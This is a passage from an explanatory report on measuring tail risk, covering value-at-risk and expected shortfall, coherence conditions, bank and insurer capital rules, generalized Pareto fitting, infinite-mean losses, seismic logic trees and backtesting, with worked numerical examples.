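Suppose a company sets aside a reserve s at the start of the year. If the loss exceeds s, the company pays a penalty of 1 / (1 − α) dollars for each dollar of the excess, which is 100 dollars at the 99% level. The company chooses s to minimize the sum of the reserve and the expected penalty. The minimum sum is the ES, and the reserve that achieves it is the VaR.

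For the largest of the four events, at 99%, the totals are:

| Reserve s | Expected gap | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.785 | 278.5 | 278.5 |
| 10 | 2.426 | 242.6 | 252.6 |
| 100 | 1.798 | 179.8 | 279.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the company holds a reserve of s, one more dollar of reserve costs a dollar and saves 100 dollars whenever the loss is above s. The expected saving is therefore 100 dollars times the probability that the loss exceeds s. The extra dollar is worth it as long as that probability is more than 1%, so the company stops at the 99% VaR, where the exceedance curve falls to 1% or below.

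The formula is useful because a manager usually wants to choose a portfolio, not just measure one. It lets a computer search for the portfolio and the reserve at the same time, instead of ranking the outcomes again for every candidate portfolio to find the worst 1%. If there are N equally likely scenarios, the program gives each one a variable that must be at least zero and at least the loss minus the reserve. It then minimises the reserve plus the sum of these variables divided by (1 − α)N. As long as losses are proportional to the amounts invested, the problem is linear, and standard software can solve it with many thousands of scenarios. Minimising VaR directly is much harder, because the program has to select which scenarios to leave in the tail, and there may be many portfolios that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

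Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the approach to loss distributions with jumps, including those from a finite list of scenarios. A catastrophe model outputs a finite list of simulated years, so this version applies to it. ES is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so a portfolio with a low ES must also have a low VaR. But a portfolio with a low VaR can still have a high ES, as the example of the trader who insures against D shows.

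### Four conditions for a measure of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked what properties any sensible measure should have. They proposed four, and called a measure with all of them coherent. Writing ρ(X) for the measured risk of a loss X:

- Monotonicity: if X is no larger than Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of k raises the measured risk by exactly k, and adding k in cash lowers it by k.
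- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number h multiplies the measured risk by h.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two risks never produces more measured risk than the two had apart.

The second condition lets a supervisor read the measure as an amount of capital, because a company that adds that much cash reduces its measured risk to zero. The third condition is the easiest to dispute, because an investor who has to sell a very large holding quickly will drive the price down. A position ten times the size can therefore be more than ten times as risky.

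VaR satisfies the first three conditions but can break the fourth. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of defaulting and losing 100. Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because its chance of loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is above 5%, and the chance that both default is 0.16%. The 95% VaR of the two loans together is therefore 100, which is more than the sum of their separate VaRs, zero.

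ES does not have this problem. In the worst 5% of outcomes, a single loan defaults four times out of five, so its 95% ES is 80. The pair's ES is 103.2, which is less than 160, the sum of the two loans' separate ES values. Acerbi and Tasche use a variation with two bonds that never default at the same time, and find that VaR and the loose definitions of ES fail in the same way.

The failure could lead a lender to make the wrong choice. A lender who puts 100 into one of these loans has a 95% VaR of zero. Lending 50 to each of two borrowers instead raises the VaR to 50, even though it cuts the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%. ES, by contrast, falls from 80 to 51.6. A bank that sets a separate VaR limit for each trading desk has a related problem, since every desk may be within its limit while the whole bank's VaR exceeds the sum of the limits.

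A table of 10,000 simulated years for two portfolios shows why ES always passes this test. In the 100 years with the largest combined losses, the first portfolio's average loss can't be higher than its average over its own 100 worst years, and the same is true of the second. Adding the two shows that the combined ES is at most the sum of the separate ones. This holds however the losses are related. If both portfolios have their worst years at the same time, the combined ES equals the sum and there is no benefit from combining them.

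Like ES, the mean loss and the largest possible loss are coherent. Artzner and colleagues showed that any coherent measure can be expressed as the highest expected loss across a set of scenarios, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. The mean uses only one scenario. The 99% ES uses every scenario that multiplies the original probabilities by no more than 100. In the four-event example, the highest expected loss across these scenarios is 253. It occurs when the chance that D is the year's largest event rises from 0.2% to 20%, C's chance rises from 0.5% to 50%, and B has the remaining 30%.

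### How often VaR breaks the rule

Defenders of VaR can reply that the two loans are a special case. Combining risks lowers VaR for many ordinary portfolios. In Verisk's report, for example, the regions' 1% losses add up to far more than the 1% loss for the whole world.

When losses are normally distributed, VaR is subadditive at any level above 50%. It equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which is 2.33 at the 99% level. Means add up exactly, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. The same argument applies to elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes some with fairly heavy tails.

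Heavy tails alone don't usually make VaR violate subadditivity either. Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to x to the power −a. Very large totals from two independent risks of this kind nearly always come from one of them, so the chance that the total exceeds a high threshold is about twice the chance for one alone. The VaR of the pair is therefore about 2 to the power 1/a times the VaR of one, and subadditivity requires that multiple to be at most 2. When a is 3, a common estimate for daily share returns, the multiple is 1.26 and diversification reduces VaR. Subadditivity fails in the far tail only when a is below 1, and then the mean is infinite too.

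The four-event example falls between these cases. Its mean is finite because no event is worse than D, but from A to D its curve falls about as slowly as one with a between 0.5 and 0.7. The curve also drops in steps, which can make VaR jump when risks are combined. Suppose two companies each face their own independent set of the four events. The 99.8% VaR of the year's total loss is 200 for each company, but 1,000 if they merge, which is more than the sum of 400. This happens because each company's chance of a D is just under the 0.2% cut-off, while the merged company's chance is about 0.4%. At 99.5%, the VaR is 100 for each company and 101 for the merged company, which is less than the sum of 200.

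So the objection matters little for a bank's portfolio of widely traded shares and bonds, but much more for loans, catastrophe bonds and other contracts whose losses are rare but large. It also matters when someone adds up the VaRs of separate companies or hazards and assumes that the total is at least as large as the combined VaR, because the total can be too low when losses are rare and very large.

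### The levels regulators require

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers since 2016, sets required capital at the 99.5% VaR over one year. If the calculation is right, an insurer that holds exactly this much capital has no more than a 1-in-200 chance of losing more than that within the year. Most insurers use a standard formula meant to match that level, though supervisors can approve an insurer's own model. The Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% ES over one year.

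VaR suits shareholders, who can lose no more than they have invested and so mainly need to know how likely the company is to fail. Policyholders and taxpayers bear any losses beyond the company's capital, so they also need to know how large those losses could be, which ES partly indicates.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for banks. From 1996 its rules let banks with approved models base their capital for trading losses on a 99% VaR over ten trading days. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Committee replaced this measure with a 97.5% ES in its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). The basic horizon is still ten days, with longer ones for assets that take longer to sell. The Committee kept VaR, at 99.9% over one year, for the risk that issuers of bonds and shares default.

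For a normal distribution, the new 97.5% ES nearly equals the old 99% VaR, despite the lower confidence level. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The 97.5% VaR is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.0584. Dividing that height by 1 − α, which is 0.025, gives an ES 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. When the Committee consulted on the change in 2013, it said that 97.5% would capture a broadly similar amount of risk to the old rule and give more stable results than a higher level would.

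The new measure is higher than the old one when tails are heavier. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal, the 97.5% ES is 11% above the 99% VaR. For the four events, the ES is more than ten times the VaR. This table compares all four rules by applying each rule's measure and level to a normal distribution and to the largest of the four events. The bank rules use a horizon of days, not a year, so for them the last column illustrates only the effect of the level.

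| Rules | Measure and level | Normal distribution (standard deviations above the mean) | Four-event example ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, from 1996 | 99% VaR | 2.33 | 10 |
| Basel, revised | 97.5% ES | 2.34 | 107 |
| Solvency II | 99.5% VaR | 2.58 | 100 |
| Swiss Solvency Test | 99% ES | 2.67 | 253 |

The strictest of the four regulatory standards requires about 15% more than the most lenient on a normal distribution, the one textbooks use most, but 25 times as much on the four events. The choice of which standard to borrow therefore matters a great deal when reporting catastrophes.

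The Basel standard is binding only in countries that have adopted it, and adoption has been slow. The revised rules were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. According to the Basel Committee, the revised market risk standard was in force in just over 40% of member jurisdictions by 30 September 2026, compared with about 85% for the revised standards on credit and operational risk. Canada, China and Japan introduced the market risk standard for 2024, and Switzerland, Hong Kong and Singapore followed in January 2025. The Tribune's *RBI issues final Basel III market risk capital rules for banks* (2026) gives a start date of 1 April 2027 for India. The Indian central bank's 2023 draft proposed the simplified standardised approach, which uses fixed formulas and does not require banks to calculate ES.

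The European Union has applied most of the Basel package since 1 January 2025, but it postponed the market risk rules first to 2026 and then to 1 January 2027, according to a review of the legislation on JD Supra. In June 2026 the European Commission softened these rules for a further three years, which Reuters called a delay in *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that adjusted rules apply from January 2027, with a multiplier that offsets the extra capital some banks would otherwise need. The European Parliament and the member states had up to six months to object.

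Even where the rules apply, ES matters only to banks that use their own models. The others use a standardised approach, for which the regulator sets the risk weights and correlations. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that June's relief did little to encourage European banks to use internal models. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that in December dealers were asking the Commission for a new correlation parameter so that the standardised approach would give them credit for diversifying across asset classes.

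The Bank of England issued final rules in January 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. In 2025, it had proposed starting most of the package in January 2027 and the part on internal market risk models in January 2028.

American regulators' latest proposal, published on 19 March 2026, set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the rules to be final before the end of the year. According to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), the March version would cut the big Wall Street banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by as much as 20%. Until new rules take effect, American banks with large trading businesses will keep calculating a 99% VaR.

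## How far into the tail a reported figure can be trusted

A 250-year loss can be wrong because the program simulated too few years, because an analyst extended the curve past the data, or because the whole curve rests on a mistaken assumption. More computing time reduces only the first error, which is usually the smallest.

### Forty years out of ten thousand

In a catalogue of 10,000 simulated years, the 250-year loss is the 40th largest. Another run would draw different years and so give a somewhat different figure. The model's exact 250-year loss is the one an endless simulation would give. The number of years in a run with losses above it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.3. In 95% of runs, that number is between about 28 and 52, so the exact loss probably lies between the 28th and 52nd largest losses in the catalogue.

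The resulting range of losses depends on how steeply the curve falls. If doubling the loss cuts its probability to a quarter, the range runs from 12% below the estimate to 20% above it. If doubling the loss only halves its probability, the range runs from 23% below to 43% above.

| Return period (years) | Years above the exact loss in a 10,000-year run (95% range) | The same in a 1,000,000-year run |
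|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 9,805 to 10,195 |
| 250 | 28 to 52 | 3,876 to 4,124 |
| 1,000 | 4 to 16 | 938 to 1,062 |
| 10,000 | 0 to 3 | 80 to 120 |

Expected shortfall can be much less stable than value-at-risk. In the four-event example, nearly every run of 10,000 years gives the correct 99% VaR of 10. The 99% ES, whose exact value is 253, falls between about 165 and 340 in 95% of runs, because each extra occurrence of D adds about 10 to it. VaR is unstable only near a jump, as at the 500-year loss, where about half the runs give 1,000 instead of the exact 100.

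Simulating four times as many years halves the sampling error, but a longer run only brings the estimate closer to the figure the model implies. If an analyst enters 0.002 for D's frequency and the true value is 0.003, ten million simulated years will give a precise estimate of the wrong curve. Comparing the model with real losses might reveal the mistake.

### Fitting a tail to recorded losses

Many kinds of loss have no physical model to simulate, only a list of past cases. Banks have such lists for operational losses, which come from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and damage to buildings. To estimate losses larger than any on the list, analysts fit a formula to the largest recorded losses and extend it.

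The usual formula is the generalized Pareto distribution. A theorem from the 1970s, due to Pickands and to Balkema and de Haan, shows that for most common continuous distributions the amount by which losses exceed a threshold approaches this shape as the threshold rises. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) give that theorem as the main reason for its popularity. Suppose k of n recorded losses exceed a threshold u. For any larger loss x, the estimated exceedance probability is:

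P(L > x) = (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how slowly the tail falls. If ξ is zero, the tail falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding a very large loss x falls in proportion to x to the power −1/ξ, so ξ equals 1/a, where a is the power from the previous section. At a ξ of 0.5, doubling x cuts that probability to a quarter, and at a ξ of 1 it halves it.

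Solving the formula for x gives the VaR, and averaging over the tail gives the ES:

VaR_α = u + (β/ξ) × [ ((1 − α) × n/k)^(−ξ) − 1 ]

ES_α = (VaR_α + β − ξu) / (1 − ξ), if ξ is less than 1

As the confidence level rises, VaR becomes so large that β and u hardly affect the ratio of ES to VaR, which approaches 1/(1 − ξ). This limit is 1.5 when ξ is one third, a common estimate for daily share returns. It is 2 when ξ is 0.5 and about 11 when ξ is 0.91.

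A fit to real losses shows how uncertain ξ can be. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, reuse the results of Moscadelli (2004), who analysed about 47,000 operational losses from 89 banks. Of the 1,109 losses in asset management, 107 exceeded the threshold of 235, and the fit gave a scale of 314 and a ξ of 0.85. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Here it is 0.18, so a 95% range for ξ runs from 0.5 to 1.2. The table applies the formulas at the middle and both ends of that range, keeping the scale at 314. The levels refer to single losses, not years, and the amounts are in the units of the data.

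| ξ | 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR | 99.99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,560 | 5,780 | 19,100 | 3,510 |
| 0.85 | 2,400 | 17,800 | 127,000 | 16,800 |
| 1.20 | 3,950 | 62,900 | 998,000 | infinite |

At 99%, where about eleven recorded losses lie beyond the estimate, the highest VaR is 2.5 times the lowest. At 99.9%, with about one loss beyond the estimate, the ratio is 11, and at 99.99%, well outside the data, it is 52. A full calculation would also vary the scale, which would narrow the gaps somewhat because a fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower scale. The ES is the least reliable figure, since an infinite ES is consistent with the data even at 99%.

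The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. A low threshold brings in moderate losses that may not follow the formula, while a high one leaves few losses to fit. A common rule is to use the largest 5% of losses. Another is to estimate ξ at many thresholds and look for a range over which it stays steady. The classic tool for this is Hill's estimator, which takes the k largest losses and averages how far their logarithms exceed the logarithm of the smallest of them. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, show a steady range for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, with ξ at about 1.2. They also mention AT&T share data for which no such range exists.

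Some analysts have no losses to fit. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, considers a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. The proposed model takes picking times from data on older machines, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts choose both that probability and ξ, to be revised as real failures accumulate. This is a reasonable way to start, but until those failures accumulate, the far tail reflects only the experts' judgement. Choosing a ξ of 0.8 instead of 0.5, for example, makes ES five times VaR far into the tail instead of twice.

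### Infinite means

When ξ is 1 or more, the fitted distribution has an infinite mean and an infinite ES at every level, because the area under its exceedance curve is infinite. At a ξ of 1, the curve far into the tail falls to a tenth of its height each time the loss grows tenfold. The stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 is therefore ten times as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000 and a tenth as high, so it adds the same area, as does every later tenfold stretch. At a higher ξ, each stretch adds more area than the one before.

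Chen and Wang collect published estimates that reach this range. They report the power a, converted here to ξ.

| Losses | Estimated ξ |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Some windstorms | about 1.4 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Cyber attacks and failures | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| A French insurer's marine losses | about 1.1 |

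They chose these cases to show that infinite-mean models occur in practice, so the table doesn't show how common they are. Some of the evidence is also weak. Six of Moscadelli's eight business lines have an estimated ξ above 1, but only two are significantly above 1 at the 95% level by Chen and Wang's count, or three by Cirillo and Taleb's.

The average of past losses is always finite, even when the mean of the underlying distribution is infinite. In that case, the average doesn't settle as more losses are added, but drifts down during quiet periods and jumps with each new largest loss. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, examined the problems that infinite means create for the loss distribution approach (LDA), in which a bank models the frequency and size of its operational losses and sets its capital from the tail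 of the total. They also questioned how much a bank could gain from diversification. Cirillo and Taleb take from their work the phrase "one loss causes ruin", meaning that a single loss can use up all of a bank's capital, however many smaller ones it has survived. If one business line has an infinite mean loss, the mean loss for the whole bank is infinite too.

The four-event example has a mean of 2.8 only because the list stops at D. Suppose the list had a fifth event, E, ten times as costly as D and two and a half times rarer. E would contribute 8 a year and raise the mean to 10.8, while the 99% VaR would still be 10.

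### What a cap restores

Cirillo and Taleb object that no bank can lose an infinite amount. A bank worth $10 billion is equally ruined by a loss of $10 billion or $15 billion, so its losses have a maximum, and a distribution with a maximum has a finite mean. The maximum is seldom visible in the data because no recorded loss comes near it. To demonstrate this, they drew 1,000 losses from a heavy-tailed distribution capped at 100 million. The standard fit gave a ξ of 1.22, which implies an infinite mean, although the true mean was 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, well below the true mean.

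Their remedy is to stretch the scale of losses so that the cap moves to infinity. With a cap of 100 billion and a lower limit near zero, a loss of 1 billion becomes 1.005 billion, 50 billion becomes 69 billion and 99 billion becomes 461 billion. They fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched losses and then undo the stretching. The fitted curve hardly changes for ordinary losses, but in the far tail the probability of exceeding a given loss falls smoothly to zero at the cap.

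For Moscadelli's corporate finance losses, the cap barely changes the 99% VaR, which falls from 9,743 to 9,738. The fitted ξ is above 1, so the ES is infinite without the cap. With the cap, the ES is 191,177, about twenty times the VaR. Halving the cap lowers the ES by 13%. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that only a change in the cap's order of magnitude matters much.

That may be good enough for a bank, which knows roughly what it is worth. But the cap covers only the bank's own loss. Cirillo and Taleb explicitly exclude losses that spread to the rest of the financial system, which matter most to the public.

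When losses are deaths, the natural cap is the world's population, about 8 billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an event that kills more than a million people, and that above a million the tail follows a power law with a ξ of 1.25. The 99% VaR is one million deaths with or without a cap. If any toll above 8 billion is counted as 8 billion, the 99% ES is finite, at 26 million. Of that, 6 million comes from the case in which everyone dies and another 9 million from events that kill more than 800 million but not everyone, so more than half of the ES depends on events far larger than any on record. With a ξ of 1.1 the ES would be about 15 million, and with 1.4 about 43 million.

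Chen and Wang accept that the money in the world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these models often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a limit or a thinner tail can give varying or misleading results. If an infinite mean is possible, they advise relying on ranks instead of averages. Moscadelli used a rank-based measure, the median of the losses beyond the VaR. This median is always finite, but for a continuous distribution the median of the worst 1% of losses is just the 99.5% VaR.

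### A family of curves

A curve may be unreliable because of fitting errors or because experts disagree about the physics, the past record or the strength of buildings. Kaplan and Garrick addressed such disagreement by drawing many curves instead of one, and earthquake engineers now do this routinely. The engineers usually plot how hard the ground shakes at a site on the horizontal axis, instead of financial loss.

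Seismic hazard analysts generate exceedance curves with a logic tree. Each fork is a question on which experts differ, such as how often a fault ruptures, and each branch is an answer with a weight. Each path through the tree gives one exceedance curve, whose weight is the product of the weights along the path. At each level of shaking, the mean curve shows the weighted average of the probabilities from all these curves. Half of the weight at that level lies below the median curve, and 84% lies below the 84th-percentile curve.

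The four-event example can have such a family too. Suppose five experts, with equal weights, put D's annual frequency at 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.0068. The average is still 0.002. These are the probabilities that the largest event of a year exceeds three amounts:

| Curve | Exceeds 1 | Exceeds 10 | Exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.49% | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| Median | 2.57% | 0.60% | 0.10% |
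| Highest | 3.13% | 1.17% | 0.68% |
| Mean | 2.66% | 0.70% | 0.20% |

The mean curve is the single curve from the earlier sections. The other curves show that the experts nearly agree about small losses but differ by a factor of 34 about the largest. D is a 500-year event on the mean curve and a 1,000-year event on the median curve.

Insurers often discard information about how much their models disagree when they combine them. In one method that Homer and Li describe, a program fills each of 10,000 simulated years by choosing one of two models at random and copying a year from it. The resulting curve is the weighted mean of the two models' curves, and anyone who receives only that curve can't tell whether the models agreed. Florida's state hurricane fund uses a weighted average of five models in setting its rates.

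Nuclear engineers more often publish the spread. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) compares thirty studies of individual sites, nearly all of them nuclear. It cites earlier work on the most elaborate kind of study, in which the shaking on the 84th-percentile curve was typically about 2.5 times that on the 16th-percentile curve at the same annual frequency. In some regional and national studies it was only about 1.6 times. A narrow band may therefore mean that the analysts considered fewer possibilities, not that they knew more. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas also found, contrary to their expectation, that the spread stayed about the same from roughly 1-in-500-year to 1-in-100,000-year shaking. In the four-event family, the spread does change with rarity, because all the doubt concerns one event.

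### The mean curve or a percentile

Engineers have argued for decades about which curve should supply a building's single design figure. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argue that the mean is always preferable to any percentile when a decision requires a single curve. They consider it consistent with modern interpretations of probability, with safety goals and with cost-benefit analysis. The five experts' estimates illustrate the cost-benefit point. A barrier that prevents D saves 2.0 a year on the mean frequency but only 1.0 on the median, because the median ignores how far the highest estimate lies above the rest.

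Others, including Abrahamson and Bommer (2005), describe the hazard by percentiles. One argument for this is that percentiles are more stable than the mean. The estimate of 0.0068 accounts for 68% of the sum used to calculate the mean. If the expert who chose it left the panel, the mean frequency would fall from 0.002 to 0.0008, but the median would fall only from 0.001 to 0.00075. The mean proved similarly unstable in a real case from around 1990, when two American organisations studied the same nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. According to Cornell's 1992 analysis, which Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recount, their median curves were similar, but one organisation expressed more uncertainty, so its estimates had a wider spread and a significantly higher mean.

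Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva object to the mean on different grounds in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis). They imagine two boys with biased coins. Tim has two, which come up heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom has three, which come up heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random before each toss, and then one of his coins, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is tossed every time, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. An earthquake fault resembles the single coin. The mean may be a sensible summary, but it isn't the frequency to expect, and testing a set of models by their mean alone could lead scientists to reject good ones.

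Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies to the objection that the axioms of probability forbid treating logic-tree weights as probabilities. He considers this an obstacle only for someone who believes that a branch represents a model as "true".

The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* explains a more serious defect in percentile curves. Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on how the analyst builds the model. One analyst may treat earthquakes in a region as random, with a known average rate. Another may model the same region as a set of hidden faults whose number and positions are unknown. Both can arrive at the same mean curve, but the second has much more uncertainty about the model, so all the percentile curves differ, including the median. A rule based on the 84th percentile would then set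 different building requirements for the same state of knowledge.

The panel considered the mean enough only if nobody expects to learn much during the life of the project. Otherwise the mean may change, and strengthening a finished power station is very expensive, while discovering that it was stronger than necessary saves little. The panel therefore suggested showing the decision-maker each expert's mean curve. These curves don't depend on where an expert draws the line between chance and ignorance, and they give some idea of how far the overall mean could shift.

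The spread of estimates matters even to someone who wants only the mean. Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that leaving out uncertainty about the inputs can bias the mean. An analyst who used only the middle of the five experts' estimates for D would report an average annual loss of 1.8 instead of 2.8. The National Research Council panel was less concerned, saying that best estimates often give results close to the mean. That is plausible when the estimates are spread evenly around the middle, but not when one is several times higher than the rest.

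Analysts must also choose whether to average the probabilities or the values at a fixed return period. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Bommer and Scherbaum, 2008) suggests that averaging the shaking at a fixed return period may be more rational, since engineers design for a fixed return period. Shaking varies smoothly, so the average is at least a level that could occur. When losses can take only certain values, the average may be one that could not occur, as with the 550 that came from averaging two experts' 400-year losses.

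### Two frequencies and fifty years

The mean annual probability gives the right chance of a disaster in the coming year, but compounding it gives the wrong chance for a run of years. Suppose the annual probability is either 0.1% or 10%, with both values equally credible, so the mean is 5.05%. Compounding that mean gives a 7.5% chance (0.9495^50) of fifty years without a disaster.

The correct method is to calculate the chance of fifty quiet years under each possible annual probability, then average the results. That chance is 95.1% at 0.1% a year and 0.5% at 10% a year, so the average is 48%. Compounding the mean probability gives the wrong answer because it treats each year as a new draw between the two probabilities, when the same unknown probability applies throughout.

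Uncertainty about the annual probability also makes bad outcomes more likely. The expected number of disasters in fifty years is about 2.5 with or without that uncertainty, but including it raises the chance of eight or more from 0.3% to 6%. An insurer with fifty separate policies, all subject to the same unknown probability, would face the same chances in a single year. Selling more policies would not diversify the uncertainty away, because it is common to all of them.

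Experience also changes the mean. After ten quiet years the 0.1% figure looks more credible, and by Bayes' rule the mean falls from 5.05% to 2.7%. After fifty quiet years, it falls to 0.15%. A single disaster in the first year would instead raise the mean from 5.05% to 9.9%. The National Research Council panel wanted decision-makers to allow for this kind of movement.

Return periods make the disagreement harder to see. The two probabilities correspond to return periods of 1,000 years and 10 years, which average 505 years. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a return period of about 20 years, from the same two opinions.

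### A percentile of an average is not value-at-risk

Suppose the disaster costs 100. The expected annual loss is 0.1 if the lower probability is right and 10 if the higher one is. An analyst could truthfully report a mean estimate of 5.05 for the expected annual loss and a 95th percentile of 10. The actual loss in any year is either 0 or 100, never 10, but a reader used to banking terms might take the 10 for a 95% VaR, an amount that losses exceed in at most 5% of years.

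| | Expected annual loss | Actual annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 0.1 or 10 | 0 or 100 |
| Mean | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 90% point | 10 | 0 |
| 95% point | 10 | 100 |
| 95% point if research fixed the probability at 5.05% | 5.05 | 100 |

A percentile of the expected loss measures uncertainty about an average, whereas VaR measures how large the loss in a year could be. Reporting the percentile as VaR overstates VaR at the 90% level and understates it at 95%. As the last row shows, if research settled the probability, the percentile would fall to 5.05 while the VaR would stay at 100.

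The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse because both can come from the same simulation. A program might draw 1,000 possible sets of frequencies and simulate 10,000 years with each. Averaging the losses within each set gives 1,000 estimates of the expected loss, and their percentiles show how uncertain that average is. Pooling all ten million years and ranking them by loss gives the mean exceedance curve, from which an analyst can read VaR and ES. Keeping a separate curve for each set gives the family of curves. A program that multiplies uncertain frequencies by uncertain average losses, without simulating individual years, produces only a distribution of expected losses. This distinction matters when reading the AI risk models of the organisation SaferAI.

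A VaR can itself be uncertain, and reporting that uncertainty takes a second percentage. With the five experts' estimates for D, the 200-year loss is 100 on four of the curves and 1,000 on the fifth. An analyst could report a 99.5% VaR of 100, with a 20% chance that the true figure is 1,000.

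## Checking tail figures against what happened

A bank that forecasts its one-day value-at-risk learns the next day whether its loss exceeded the forecast, which gives it about 250 comparisons a year. An insurer that estimates a 1-in-200-year loss gets one comparison a year, so nearly all the statistical evidence on how accurate tail figures are comes from banks.

### Counting the days beyond VaR

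Banks call this check backtesting. If a 99% VaR is right, losses exceed it on 1% of days on average, or 2.5 days in a year of 250. Each such day is an exceedance, which bankers also call an exception. Even with a perfect model, the number of exceedances varies by chance. If the days are independent, the number follows a binomial distribution, with no exceedances in 8% of years and five or more in 11%.

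The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceedances in 250 trading days. Each zone has a multiplier that scales up the capital requirement calculated with the bank's model. The last three columns give the chance of landing in each zone when the true daily chance of a loss exceeding the VaR is 1%, 2% or 4%.

| Zone | Exceedances | Multiplier | 1% of days | 2% of days | 4% of days |
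|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 2.7% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 42.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 54.5% |

If a bank's losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should, the bank has a 44% chance of a green result. A rule that failed every bank with three or more exceedances would cut that chance to 12%, but it would also fail 46% of banks with accurate models. The Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark. It treats amber as a range in which the model could be right or wrong, and expects supervisors to ask the bank for more information before they act.

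The multipliers roughly correct for the understatement that the exceedances imply. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the bank has reported a 98% VaR instead of a 99% one. For a normal distribution, the 99% figure is about 1.14 times the 98% figure, and raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 increases capital by 13%. Heavier tails would need a larger correction, which the Committee says it considered when it set the steps.

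The number of exceedances also depends on which profit or loss a bank compares with the forecast. VaR describes the positions the bank held at the previous day's close, but the actual result includes trades made since then. The Basel Committee requires banks to count exceedances twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if positions had stayed fixed, and to use the higher count. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a single trading desk loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 exceedances at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, in a year. These tests still use VaR, although banks now calculate their capital requirements from expected shortfall.

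A count of exceedances doesn't show whether they are clustered. If a model is right, the chance of an exceedance tomorrow is still 1% even if there was one today. A good model produces about ten exceedances in four years, but if all ten fall in one fortnight, the model did not adjust to a change in the market. Statisticians therefore test for clustering as well as for the rate.

### Thirty years of a 200-year loss

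An insurer could apply the same test to its 1-in-200-year loss, the level Solvency II uses. It would need 500 years of results to expect 2.5 exceedances. The table shows what it might see in thirty years if its reported 200-year loss really has a different return period, assuming constant risk and independent years.

| True return period (years) | No exceedance | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
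| 200 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 50 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 20 | 21% | 34% | 45% |

The Committee's rule for drawing the zones would make one exceedance in thirty years amber and three red. An insurer whose losses exceed the figure four times as often as they should would still have a 55% chance of a clean record, with no exceedances in those thirty years. A bank with the same fault has a 2.7% chance of a green result after a single year. A clean record is also weak evidence that the insurer's figure is accurate, because it lowers the odds that the true return period is 50 years rather than 200 by only about a third.

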